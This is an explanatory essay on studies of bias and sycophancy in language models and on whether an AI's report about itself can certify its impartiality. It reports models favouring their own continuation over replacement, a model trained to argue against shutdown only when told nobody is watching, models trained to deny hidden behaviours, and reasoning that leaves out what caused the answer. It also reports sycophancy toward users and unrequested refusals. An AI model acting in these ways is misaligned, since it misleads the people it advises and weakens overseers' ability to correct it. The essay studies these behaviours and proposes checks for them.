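Lehr and colleagues repeated six of their twelve advice tests with a line added to the system prompt telling the model to be "neutral and unbiased". The models' preference for the option that matched their assigned identity hardly changed. The measure that gave 65.6 percent across all twelve tests gave 66.1 percent in these six without the line and 64.9 percent with it. The line made a reliable difference only when GPT-4o rated job candidates, where it removed about two fifths of the bias.

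In the word-pairing task, the same instruction lowered the share of words on which GPT-4o favoured its own name from 94 to 84 percent, and left Gemini 2.0 Flash at 99 percent. GPT-4o also refused 65 of 480 queries with the instruction and none without it. Declining to say whether "war" goes with GPT or Gemini is probably the most neutral answer available. The averages exclude refusals, so they understate the instruction's effect.

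Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models weren't just playing a role, since a model playing a neutral assistant should have stopped favouring itself. This doesn't quite follow, because the prompt still began by telling the model it was ChatGPT, and the model could still be imitating an assistant that favours itself while claiming to be neutral, as people often do.

### Measuring the bias in a single answer

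These figures are averages over hundreds of answers. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured the bias in single cases, which nobody can do with a person. They gave a model the same case with and without a fact that should not matter, such as an applicant's race, and compared the two answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

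A plain yes or no is too coarse for this comparison, because the fact may make a model less sure without changing its answer. Christian and Mazor therefore used logits, the scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next word. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds:

**logit of "yes" − logit of "no" = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")**

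A difference of 0 means that both answers are equally likely. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance of "yes", and a difference of 3 means about 20 to 1, or 95 percent. If the difference is 3 when a loan application mentions that the applicant is a woman and 1 when it doesn't, mentioning it moved the answer by 2 logits.

The logit scale can make a shift look more serious than it is. Moving from 5 to 10 logits raises the probability of "yes" only from 99.3 to 99.995 percent, which would rarely change the decision.

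### Taking the user's side

To measure sycophancy, Christian and Mazor put together 60 disputes between two people, over things like an overhanging tree or a roommate's dirty dishes. Each prompt contained both people's accounts in full, one under the heading "my side" and the other under "their side". The model had to say in one word whether it sided with "You" or "Them". Swapping the headings changed which person was the user without changing the accounts.

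On average, GPT-4.1's support for a position was 9.34 logits higher when the position belonged to the user than when it belonged to the other person. With a difference that large, the model would side with the user about 99 percent of the time in an otherwise evenly balanced dispute, whichever position the user held. Qwen's average difference was 16.10 logits. *ELEPHANT* reports a similar pattern in 11 models, which affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

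Some of the 9.34 logits may reflect a preference for a word. Let *u* be the model's pull towards the user and *w* its pull towards writing "You" instead of "Them". Both pulls help a position when it is the user's and hurt it when it isn't, so

**measured sycophancy = 2(u + w)**

and swapping the headings can't separate them. The user gets the same verdict either way, but a habit of writing "You" might have no effect once the model can answer in full sentences.

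Christian and Mazor then told GPT-4.1 to ignore which person was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, but it still favoured the user by 2.5 to 6.6 logits. When they told it not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it favoured the other person by 5.94 logits. With that instruction, the user's chance of support in an evenly balanced dispute would fall from 99 percent to about 5 percent. Qwen favoured the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction.

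GPT-4.1 overcorrected, much like the people Strack and colleagues reminded of the priming task. Removing the average bias required a shift of 9.34 logits, and the instruction produced one of 15.28. Even an instruction that brought the average to zero could have left many answers biased, because GPT-4.1 had already favoured the other person in a minority of disputes before it was given the instruction. As Christian and Mazor point out, a bias against one user doesn't make up for a bias towards another.

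### Pretending not to know

The same problem appeared with race and gender. Christian and Mazor used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, in which "yes" was always good for the person concerned. They varied the person's race and gender, and also wrote a version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the models' answers were from their answers to that blinded version, in logits and ignoring direction:

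| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a rewritten case without them | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking directly for the blinded answer moved them furthest.

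Yet the instructions also reduced some of the differences between groups. Suppose a model's blinded answer is 1 logit in favour of a loan, and its answer is 3 for Black applicants and 2 for white applicants when their race is given. If an instruction moves both to 6, the gap between the groups disappears, but both answers are further from the blinded one. Something similar seems to have happened here, because the instructions often made the models more likely to answer "yes" for everyone. Both models also continued to favour Black people under the first three instructions.

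GPT-4.1 also overcorrected in one scholarship case. It favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits without an instruction, but disfavoured them by 1.95 logits when it was asked to say what it would have decided without knowing the applicants' race or gender.

For the last row of the table, Christian and Mazor asked the models to rewrite the case without race or gender, then inserted a correct rewrite as if the models had written it. They then told the models to imagine they had never seen the original. The models no longer showed reliable differences between groups, but their answers were still far from their blinded answers. Jurors who have heard about a flood have the same difficulty setting aside what they know.

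Rewording a question can itself shift the logits, so some of the added distance may have nothing to do with race or gender. But knowing this doesn't much help a user who wants to know what the model would have decided without those facts and gets a different answer.

### Asking a fresh copy

Unlike the juror, a model can check what it would have decided without a given piece of information, such as an applicant's race. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, without the earlier conversation. If the prompt leaves out the applicant's race, the race can't influence the copy's answer. The first model receives that answer before giving its own.

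The models used the tool unreliably. GPT-4.1 called it in 24 percent of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35 percent when told to say what it would have decided without knowing them. It almost never called the tool when told not to discriminate. It never stated the person's race or gender outright in its prompts to the copy, but a third of the prompts it wrote under the "ignore" instruction revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. In the disputes, the models often gave the copy too little information.

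Christian and Mazor therefore wrote the blinded prompts themselves and put the copy's answer into the conversation. In the decisions involving race and gender, the models' final answers were closer to the blinded ones than they had been with no instruction, and no longer reliably favoured any group. In the disputes, the copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q" without learning which was the user. The models were much less sycophantic after seeing the copy's answer than after any instruction alone, although some sycophancy remained.

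A person who tries to correct her judgment after a warning has to guess how large her bias is. Querying a fresh copy of the model avoids that guess, but it uses more computing and takes longer.

### Overruling the blinded copy

Some sycophancy remained because GPT-4.1 didn't always follow the copy. It followed the copy 83 percent of the time when the copy sided with the user, and 76 percent when the copy sided with the other person. Christian and Mazor take this to mean that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since it had an unbiased answer and overruled it in the user's favour.

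The figures don't show that, because GPT-4.1 also overruled 17 percent of the answers that favoured the user. Sycophancy can't explain those, so only the difference of 7 percentage points needs a special explanation. Two separate influences could produce it without the model recognising either as a bias. Suppose the copy's answer pushes the model 1.37 logits towards agreement, and the heading "my side" pushes it 0.22 logits towards the user. The model would then agree with the copy 83 percent of the time when the copy favours the user (1.37 + 0.22 = 1.59 logits) and 76 percent of the time when it favours the other person (1.37 − 0.22 = 1.15 logits).

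A preference for the word "You" would have the same effect, because agreeing with a copy that favours the user means writing that word. The difference also wasn't statistically reliable when the model was told not to be sycophantic, although this is the instruction that favouring the user would most clearly have violated.

Telling the model that the copy's answers came from a coin toss could test whether the bias is knowing. If the model still followed the answers 7 points more often when they favoured the user, the difference would have little to do with knowingly rejecting an unbiased judgment.

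The procedure is useful even if the bias isn't deliberate, because it leaves a record. Anyone can read the copy's prompt and answer, and check whether the model overruled that answer.

### Newer models and more specific instructions

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models, and they had to give their verdicts in a single word. Some experiments on newer models have had more success with instructions, particularly ones that describe in some detail what to do.

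*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on contested yes-or-no questions. It measured sycophancy by adding a remark from the user that suggested one answer or its opposite, and comparing how often the model said "yes" after each. Telling the models not to be sycophantic only partly reduced sycophancy in Opus and Sonnet, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

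A version of considering the opposite worked better. The models answered in five steps, including stating what the answer would be if the user had suggested the reverse. When users sounded certain, the score for Opus fell from 1.40 (roughly a 25-fold difference) to 0.02. But Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, which already leaned slightly away from users' suggestions, leaned further away, with scores between −0.08 and −0.37.

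The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of considering the opposite. The five-step version also included ten worked examples and let the models write more than one word, which may have helped by itself. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that how much a model can write before answering affects how it responds when a user challenges it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering reduces sycophancy but can also mask it.

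The most encouraging results for instructions come from *FIGS* (2026), which tests longer conversations. Its detailed system prompt included instructions to hold a position under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions. The prompt reduced the rate of sycophancy from 27.4 to 8.2 percent in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4 to 24.9 percent in Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until it did well on their own scoring scheme, so it may do less well elsewhere. A stricter prompt lowered Gemini's sycophancy by another 17.5 percentage points, but the rate at which Gemini failed to acknowledge users' emotions appropriately rose by 40.9 points.

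These substantial improvements count against any general claim that instructions don't work on models. But a model can become less sycophantic by this measure while becoming unfair to users who are right. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare its answers with those of a copy that doesn't know the user's view.

### When the model is part of the question

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) used a similar paired design to study bias in a model's own favour rather than the user's. They asked 23 models to judge 1,000 proposed software upgrades twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. The test scores were the same both times, and the replacement was up to five percentage points better on average.

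GPT-5.2 rejected the upgrade when it was the existing system and recommended it when it was the replacement in 61.3 percent of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5 percent. A model answering at random would do this a quarter of the time, but it would show the opposite pattern just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues found the opposite pattern to be extremely rare. Biased models often objected to the cost of switching when they were the existing system, then dismissed the same cost when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the improvement was small, which fits Kunda's view that people believe what they can justify.

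Some of this bias may have been advocacy, since Migliarini and colleagues describe the replacement's role as arguing for its own installation. More reasoning reduced the bias but did not remove it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 69.8 percent of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and in 37.9 percent at its highest.

A fresh copy of the model could help here too, by comparing "system A" with "system B" without a prompt that identifies it as either. But some questions can't be answered without the fact that causes the bias. A model can't decide whether a landlord turned a tenant away because of her race if the prompt omits her race. In a question about a scandal at the model's developer, the copy might recognise the story even if "Company X" replaces the company's name. The copy has also had the same training as the original, so if that training made the model partial to its developer,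 hiding the user's identity or the model's name won't remove the partiality. And a model asked whether its own judgment is impartial can't leave itself out of the question.

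## Whether an AI's report about itself can certify its impartiality

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' emails, and a manager asks the model whether to replace it with a newer one. The model recommends keeping the current system. It says that switching would disrupt service for three months and that its advice is impartial.

The advice may be right, since new software often causes disruption and a biased adviser can still reach a correct conclusion. The manager has to decide how much weight to give the claim of impartiality. She has some reason to doubt it, because some of the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested often favoured whichever system the prompt said they were.

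### What a certificate needs

A report certifies a model's impartiality if it gives someone who doesn't already trust the model good reason to do so. That requires three things:

- The model has access to what caused its advice.
- The report doesn't depend on the same bias as the advice.
- An impartial model is more likely to make the report than a biased one.

A model, like a person, can remember its reasons accurately and still not know whether they were biased. It may correctly report that it allowed for three months of disruption without knowing that it would have allowed only three weeks for another system.

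The second condition can fail even when the first holds. An employee who exaggerates the cost of replacing her may know that she is exaggerating, but her reason for doing so is also a reason to deny it. A model could fail the condition without lying. If training has given it a habit of describing the present system favourably, and it treats its own advice as part of that system, the same habit may lead it to call the advice impartial.

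The manager can use the third condition without knowing anything about how the model works. Her odds that the model is impartial change in the same way as a reader's odds after a piece of evidence. She multiplies them by

**strength of the report = chance that an impartial model makes it ÷ chance that a biased model makes it**

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is impartial, and that impartial models claim to be impartial 95 percent of the time while biased models do so 90 percent of the time. Impartial models are then about 1.06 times as likely as biased ones to make the claim, so hearing it raises her estimate to 51 percent. Now suppose she instead uses a test that impartial models pass 90 percent of the time and biased models pass 20 percent of the time. Impartial models are 4.5 times as likely to pass, so a pass raises her estimate from 50 to 82 percent.

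| What the manager learns | Chance if impartial | Chance if biased | Her new probability that the model is impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
| It claims to be impartial | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| It doesn't claim to be impartial | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| It passes the test | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| It fails the test | 10% | 80% | 11% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why a claim can be true nearly every time an impartial model makes it and still provide almost no evidence of impartiality. If the manager had started at 90 percent, she would have stayed at about 90 percent after hearing the claim. She would have good reason to trust the model, but very little of that reason would come from the claim.

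Asking the model again whether it is impartial doesn't help much either. If it passed two independent tests, her confidence in its impartiality would rise from 50 to 95 percent, but it would take 55 independent claims to raise her confidence as much. She can't get those from one model, because whatever produced the first answer will probably produce the others.

People's claims of impartiality have the same weakness. Most people rate themselves as less biased than average, so such a claim does little to distinguish the biased from the unbiased.

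### What models can detect in themselves

Some experiments suggest that models have limited access to their own workings. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. This nearly meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for self-knowledge, which requires a person to do better than a well-informed outsider. The models are old now, and the advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. Predicting one's answer is also easier than knowing what caused it.

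Lindsey (2025) tested access to causes more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, inserted it into a Claude model during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and rarely claimed to notice one when he had inserted nothing.

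That result is hard to explain as a lucky guess, because the concept appeared nowhere in the conversation. But a self-serving bias would be harder to notice than an inserted concept. The experimenter adds something foreign to the model's normal activity and tells the model to look for it, while a preference for the present system would be part of that normal activity. Also, when a test misses four cases in five, finding no bias is weak evidence that there is none.

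Models have trouble even recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to name the author of a text, and a random guess would be right about 10 percent of the time. Only four or five models ever named themselves. GPT-5 and Grok were among those that almost never did, while GLM tended to name itself as the author of texts it hadn't written. A model could fail this task and still report accurately why it gave a piece of advice a moment ago. But the errors show that a model's statements about itself can follow a fixed pattern that has little to do with the particular case.

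### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the manager might look there for bias. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, checked whether such reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They added hints to test questions, and when a model changed its answer to follow a hint, its written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint.

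Hints in tests are artificial influences, but in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions for influences that nobody had planted. They had one model suggest facts that might affect a decision. For each fact, they made two versions of each application that differed in that fact, gave both to the model under test and compared its decisions. They counted a fact as a hidden bias if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the tested model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the responses where the decision had flipped.

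Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application included a sentence linking the applicant to a minority religion, a net difference of about 93 approvals across 2,500 applications. The model's explanations for its decisions can each look reasonable when read alone. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it rejected one with an explanation that treated the applicant's debts as decisive and approved the other with an explanation that good credit outweighed them.

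The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where its decision had flipped. Arcuschin and colleagues counted even a statement that religion was "not a factor" as a citation, so some of the 12.4 percent may be denials. But some decisions may have flipped by chance or because the wording changed, and in those cases the model was right not to cite religion.

Models sometimes mention such influences in their written reasoning. For many combinations of model and fact, they cited the fact often enough that Arcuschin and colleagues didn't count it as hidden. A manager who reads that the model "would prefer to remain in service" has learned something important. She learns much less from reasoning that mentions only the three months of disruption, because a biased model and an impartial one could both have written it.

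### How well models describe their own habits

Perhaps a model that can't trace the cause of one decision can still describe its general tendencies fairly accurately. A person may not know why he was late on Tuesday but know that he is often late.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models' reports about themselves match their behaviour. Earlier questionnaires had asked models about human personality traits, so a mismatch might only have shown that those traits don't fit models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' answers to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample.

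The models described themselves consistently, but their self-descriptions were only weakly related to how people rated them. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings averaged 0.09 over five traits, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.18. It was −0.14 for caution, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than the average model, while people rated it slightly more cautious than average. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could be chance. Self-described wordiness also barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

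Impartiality wasn't one of the five traits, and a correlation across models can't show how accurately any single model describes itself. But if models can't accurately report how cautious they are, which any reader can observe in their answers, it would be surprising for them to accurately report a bias that appears only when someone compares two sets of answers.

Contreras's results also bear on whether a second model could confirm the first one's report. On a trait that roughly means adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but only 0.18 with ratings by people who had read the same answers. Contreras calls this suggestive, since the difference was only just statistically reliable. The self-descriptions may have matched the other models' ratings more closely because the models had all learned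 a similar picture of a good assistant. If so, a second model may accept the first one's claim to be impartial because the claim fits that shared picture.

Models adjust their self-descriptions towards what looks good. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, models' answers to a personality survey shifted by more than one human standard deviation when they got 20 questions at a time instead of one. Presumably the longer list made it easier to recognise a personality test. Larger and more recent models generally showed a stronger effect. Since "impartial" is a flattering description, a habit like this would lead both impartial and biased models to claim it, which makes the claim weaker evidence of impartiality.

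*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) points out that language models often pass tests of prejudice that ask about social groups openly, but show widespread bias when a test doesn't mention the groups. Asking a model whether its advice is impartial is also a very open test, so the model could say yes and still be biased.

### The bias blind spot scale given to models

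Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, gave models Scopelliti and colleagues' bias blind spot scale and converted the results to a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a smaller blind spot:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.74 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.72 |
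| GPT-4o | 0.63 |
| Qwen-32b | 0.41 |

Most of these models scored about as well as people, and Qwen-32b scored much worse. The scale doesn't measure how biased a model is, so these scores don't show that DeepSeek-V3 knows its biases better than GPT-4o does. The prompt also told the models to act like a survey participant, so some of the answers may describe an imagined person.

The two models at the ends of the table are closely related, since DeepSeek-R1 Distill is Qwen-32b with further training on text from DeepSeek-R1. That training nearly doubled the blind spot score. On the other bias tests that Zhou and colleagues used, the retrained model was better than Qwen-32b at ignoring whether a conclusion was believable, but it showed more illusion of control (overestimating one's influence on events) and its decisions were more swayed by fear of regret. These tests are short, so the differences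 may not mean much. But training evidently can make a model sound more modest about its biases without making it less biased in general.

### Asking models about a tendency to resist shutdown

To measure how strong a model's self-report is as evidence, researchers need some models they know are biased and others they know are not. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made such a pair in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, giving one model a bias very like the one the manager is worried about.

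Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to argue against shutting down, replacing or scaling back AI systems, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its responses. Otherwise it judged such plans on their merits. They trained a control model on the same requests, but it always gave fair advice.

In one training example, an executive at a healthcare software company that has six months of money left wants help announcing the end of an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year. The fair response is to edit the announcement. In the biased response, the AI estimates that engineers would spend about $180,000 worth of time a year on the same work and suggests that the company reconsider. The AI never says that an AI system should be kept for its own sake, and a busy executive might well be grateful for the calculation.

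Kane and colleagues then tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal the tendency. In five, they asked a question and wrote the opening of the model's answer. For example, they asked the model to audit itself for cases in which it pushed to keep an AI running even though replacing it might be right. They began its answer by saying that there were such cases, so the model only had to describe one. The other five were unfinished documents, such as a bug report about an assistant that kept objecting to plans to take it offline. Each model completed each text 100 times, and another language model judged whether the result acknowledged, described or explained the tendency.

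The biased model and the control made this admission at indistinguishable rates. The same was true of four other pairs, which Kane and colleagues had trained with different hidden behaviours, such as leaving out risks or endorsing users' bad arguments. An admission obtained this way therefore has a strength of about 1, and would give the manager almost no evidence about whether the model is biased.

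This experiment doesn't show how often biased models deny a bias when someone simply asks, because the supplied openings pushed both models towards confessing. The control's confessions were false. A larger model might also report its own tendencies more accurately than Qwen3-8B does. Still, the biased model had learned the tendency from thousands of examples, and its answers to direct questions about the tendency showed no more knowledge of it than the control's did.

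### The case against self-certification

The argument that a model can't certify its own impartiality can be put in three premises:

1. A report certifies impartiality only if a biased model is much less likely to make it than an impartial one.
2. Biased models usually make the report too, because they can't detect their bias or because the bias also affects what they report.
3. If some biased models don't, people can find this out only by comparing the models' reports with separate measurements of their behaviour.

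A model's report therefore can't certify the model's impartiality by itself. The first premise is arithmetic. The second is an empirical claim about current models. The evidence so far mostly supports it, but it could become false. The third matters most in the long run, because it would still hold if models became much better at introspection.

One could object that the third premise implies too much. People trust a thermometer without checking it against another one every morning, and a model with a long record of accurate reports might likewise earn some trust. That seems right, and it is why the conclusion is qualified with "by itself". A good record would be a reason to trust the next report, but only because earlier reports had been checked. Developers also replace models every few months, and a record built on questions where the model had no stake may not carry over to a question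 about its own replacement.

### Training models to report honestly

Developers could try to make the second premise false. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The model often confessed to faults that it had hidden in its answer, and training modestly improved this.

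The method is a sensible response to the second condition for a certificate because it removes one reason for a model to hide a bias, but it can't give a model access to a bias it is unable to detect. Suppose the training works perfectly for any bias a model can detect, and that half of all biased models have such a bias. Those models all report it, while the other half still claim to be impartial 95 percent of the time. Biased models as a whole then make the claim 47.5 percent of the time, so its strength rises to 2, and hearing it raises the manager's confidence that the model is impartial from 50 percent to 67 percent. This is much better than 51 percent, but any biased model that still claims to be impartial has a bias it can't detect.

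Training can also push reports in the other direction. Kane and colleagues worked with AuditBench, a set of models whose makers had given each one a hidden behaviour and then trained it further not to confess to it. The models kept their hidden behaviours after this further training. A manager who sees only a denial can't tell which kind of training produced it. The developer could tell her, but may prefer that she keep the product.

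### Looking inside the model

Researchers can read a model's internal activity and retrain it, which nobody can do to a human adviser. Kane and colleagues used retraining to separate the models they couldn't tell apart by questioning. They trained each model on 450 blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small fraction of its adjustable numbers change. This limit makes a new behaviour hard to learn, so a model that picks it up easily probably had the tendency already. With 5 percent of the numbers free to change, the model that already resisted shutdown went further in that direction than its control did.

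The method also worked on a behaviour the researchers hadn't introduced. An earlier search had found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5 percent of the numbers change, the false claims about code reached 64 percent of the level full training produced. The angry outbursts and drug recommendations stayed at zero.

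Tests like these may eventually give a manager good evidence of impartiality, but the model wouldn't be certifying itself, because the evidence would come from what the researchers did to it. The method also isn't ready for that use. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there, and it requires the ability to retrain the model and examples of the suspected behaviour. They tested it on only seven of the 13 AuditBench models they considered, because the other six didn't show their intended behaviour clearly enough. One of those six, trained to promote itself subtly, would have been especially relevant here.

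### Using a report as a lead

An AI's report about itself may still help people decide where to look for bias, even though it can't certify impartiality. In the table of invented percentages, the manager's probability that a model is impartial falls from 50 to 33 percent if the model doesn't claim to be. The claim itself changes the probability much less. An admission counts for more because it is rarer and because biased models make it twice as often as impartial ones.

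A model's admission of bias is useful evidence only if nobody has pushed the model into making it. When Kane and colleagues supplied the start of a confession, the control model confessed as readily as the biased one. Asking "why are you biased towards staying in service?" risks the same result, because its wording suggests the answer.

An open question can be useful even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that GPT-4o can recognise, when prompted, that its own answers show omission bias, which is a preference for harm from inaction over harm from action. If the manager asks what might be wrong with the advice, the model may reply that it could have overstated the disruption. It may have learned from human writing that people in its position tend to do this. Its reply would then be poor evidence about its own reasoning, but the manager could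 still check the disruption figure, wherever the suggestion came from.

### Declaring an interest

The model could also stop claiming to be impartial and remind the manager that it is the system she is thinking of replacing. Professions often ask human advisers to disclose conflicts of interest in this way. Disclosure is more honest than a claim of impartiality, and it helps anyone who didn't know about the conflict.

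*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar better. Some advisers earned more if the participant guessed high, and some participants knew this. Advisers exaggerated more when participants knew about the incentive. Participants allowed for the bias, but not enough.

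Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave people worse off, as in this invented example. Suppose the jar holds $20. An adviser who doesn't disclose his incentive says $23, and the participant subtracts $1 out of general caution, so her estimate is $2 too high. An adviser who does disclose it says $27, and she subtracts $3. Her estimate is then $4 too high, even though she knew about the conflict and tried to correct for it.

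Cain and colleagues suggest that declaring an interest can make advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, and also gives them a reason to, since they expect people to discount their advice. A language model may not respond in either way, so this part of the result may not apply to the manager's case. The other part concerns the person who receives the advice, who has the same difficulty whether a human or a model declares the interest. She knows which way the advice probably leans, but not whether an estimate of three months of disruption should be ten weeks or two weeks. She may even trust the estimate more because of the disclosure.

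### What an outsider can check

The manager can learn more by changing the question than by asking the model about itself. She puts the facts about both systems into one file, including their test results, prices and the likely cost of switching. She gives the file to the model many times in fresh conversations, changing only the line that tells the model which of the two systems it is.

Suppose the model recommends keeping the present system in 70 percent of 200 runs when told it is the present system, and in 40 percent of 200 runs when told it is the replacement. The role effect is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the model recommends keeping the present system 52 percent of the time when given no identity, an estimated 18 points of the effect come from being told it is the present system and 12 from being told it is the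 replacement.

A small bias takes far more work to find. With 200 runs in each role, she could easily miss a shift as small as the 3.7 points that Arcuschin and colleagues found using 2,500 loan applications. A result from one file applies only to that file, though that may be all she needs for her decision.

She should also change the names of the two products. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had three models judge blog posts with no author's name, with the true names, and with two arrangements of false names, and she could copy that design. If the model's support follows its developer's name while the facts stay the same, it is favouring the developer, whatever the prompt says about the model's identity. Removing the names gives her something like the blinded answer that Christian and Mazor got from a fresh copy, although bias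 that doesn't depend on names could remain.

The test prompt should match the company's usual prompt. Kane and colleagues' biased model gave fair advice whenever it was told in the prompt that someone would review its responses, so mentioning an audit could hide the bias the manager is looking for. She can run the comparison both with and without mentioning an audit. If the role effect appears only when the model is told that nobody is checking, she has found a serious problem that no single set of runs would have revealed.

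Finally, the model's estimate of three months of disruption is about the company's software, so she can check it without the model. She could ask a firm that has already switched, or send a tenth of the emails to the new system for a few weeks. If the trial suggests three weeks of disruption, she can correct the estimate without settling whether the model was biased or just wrong.
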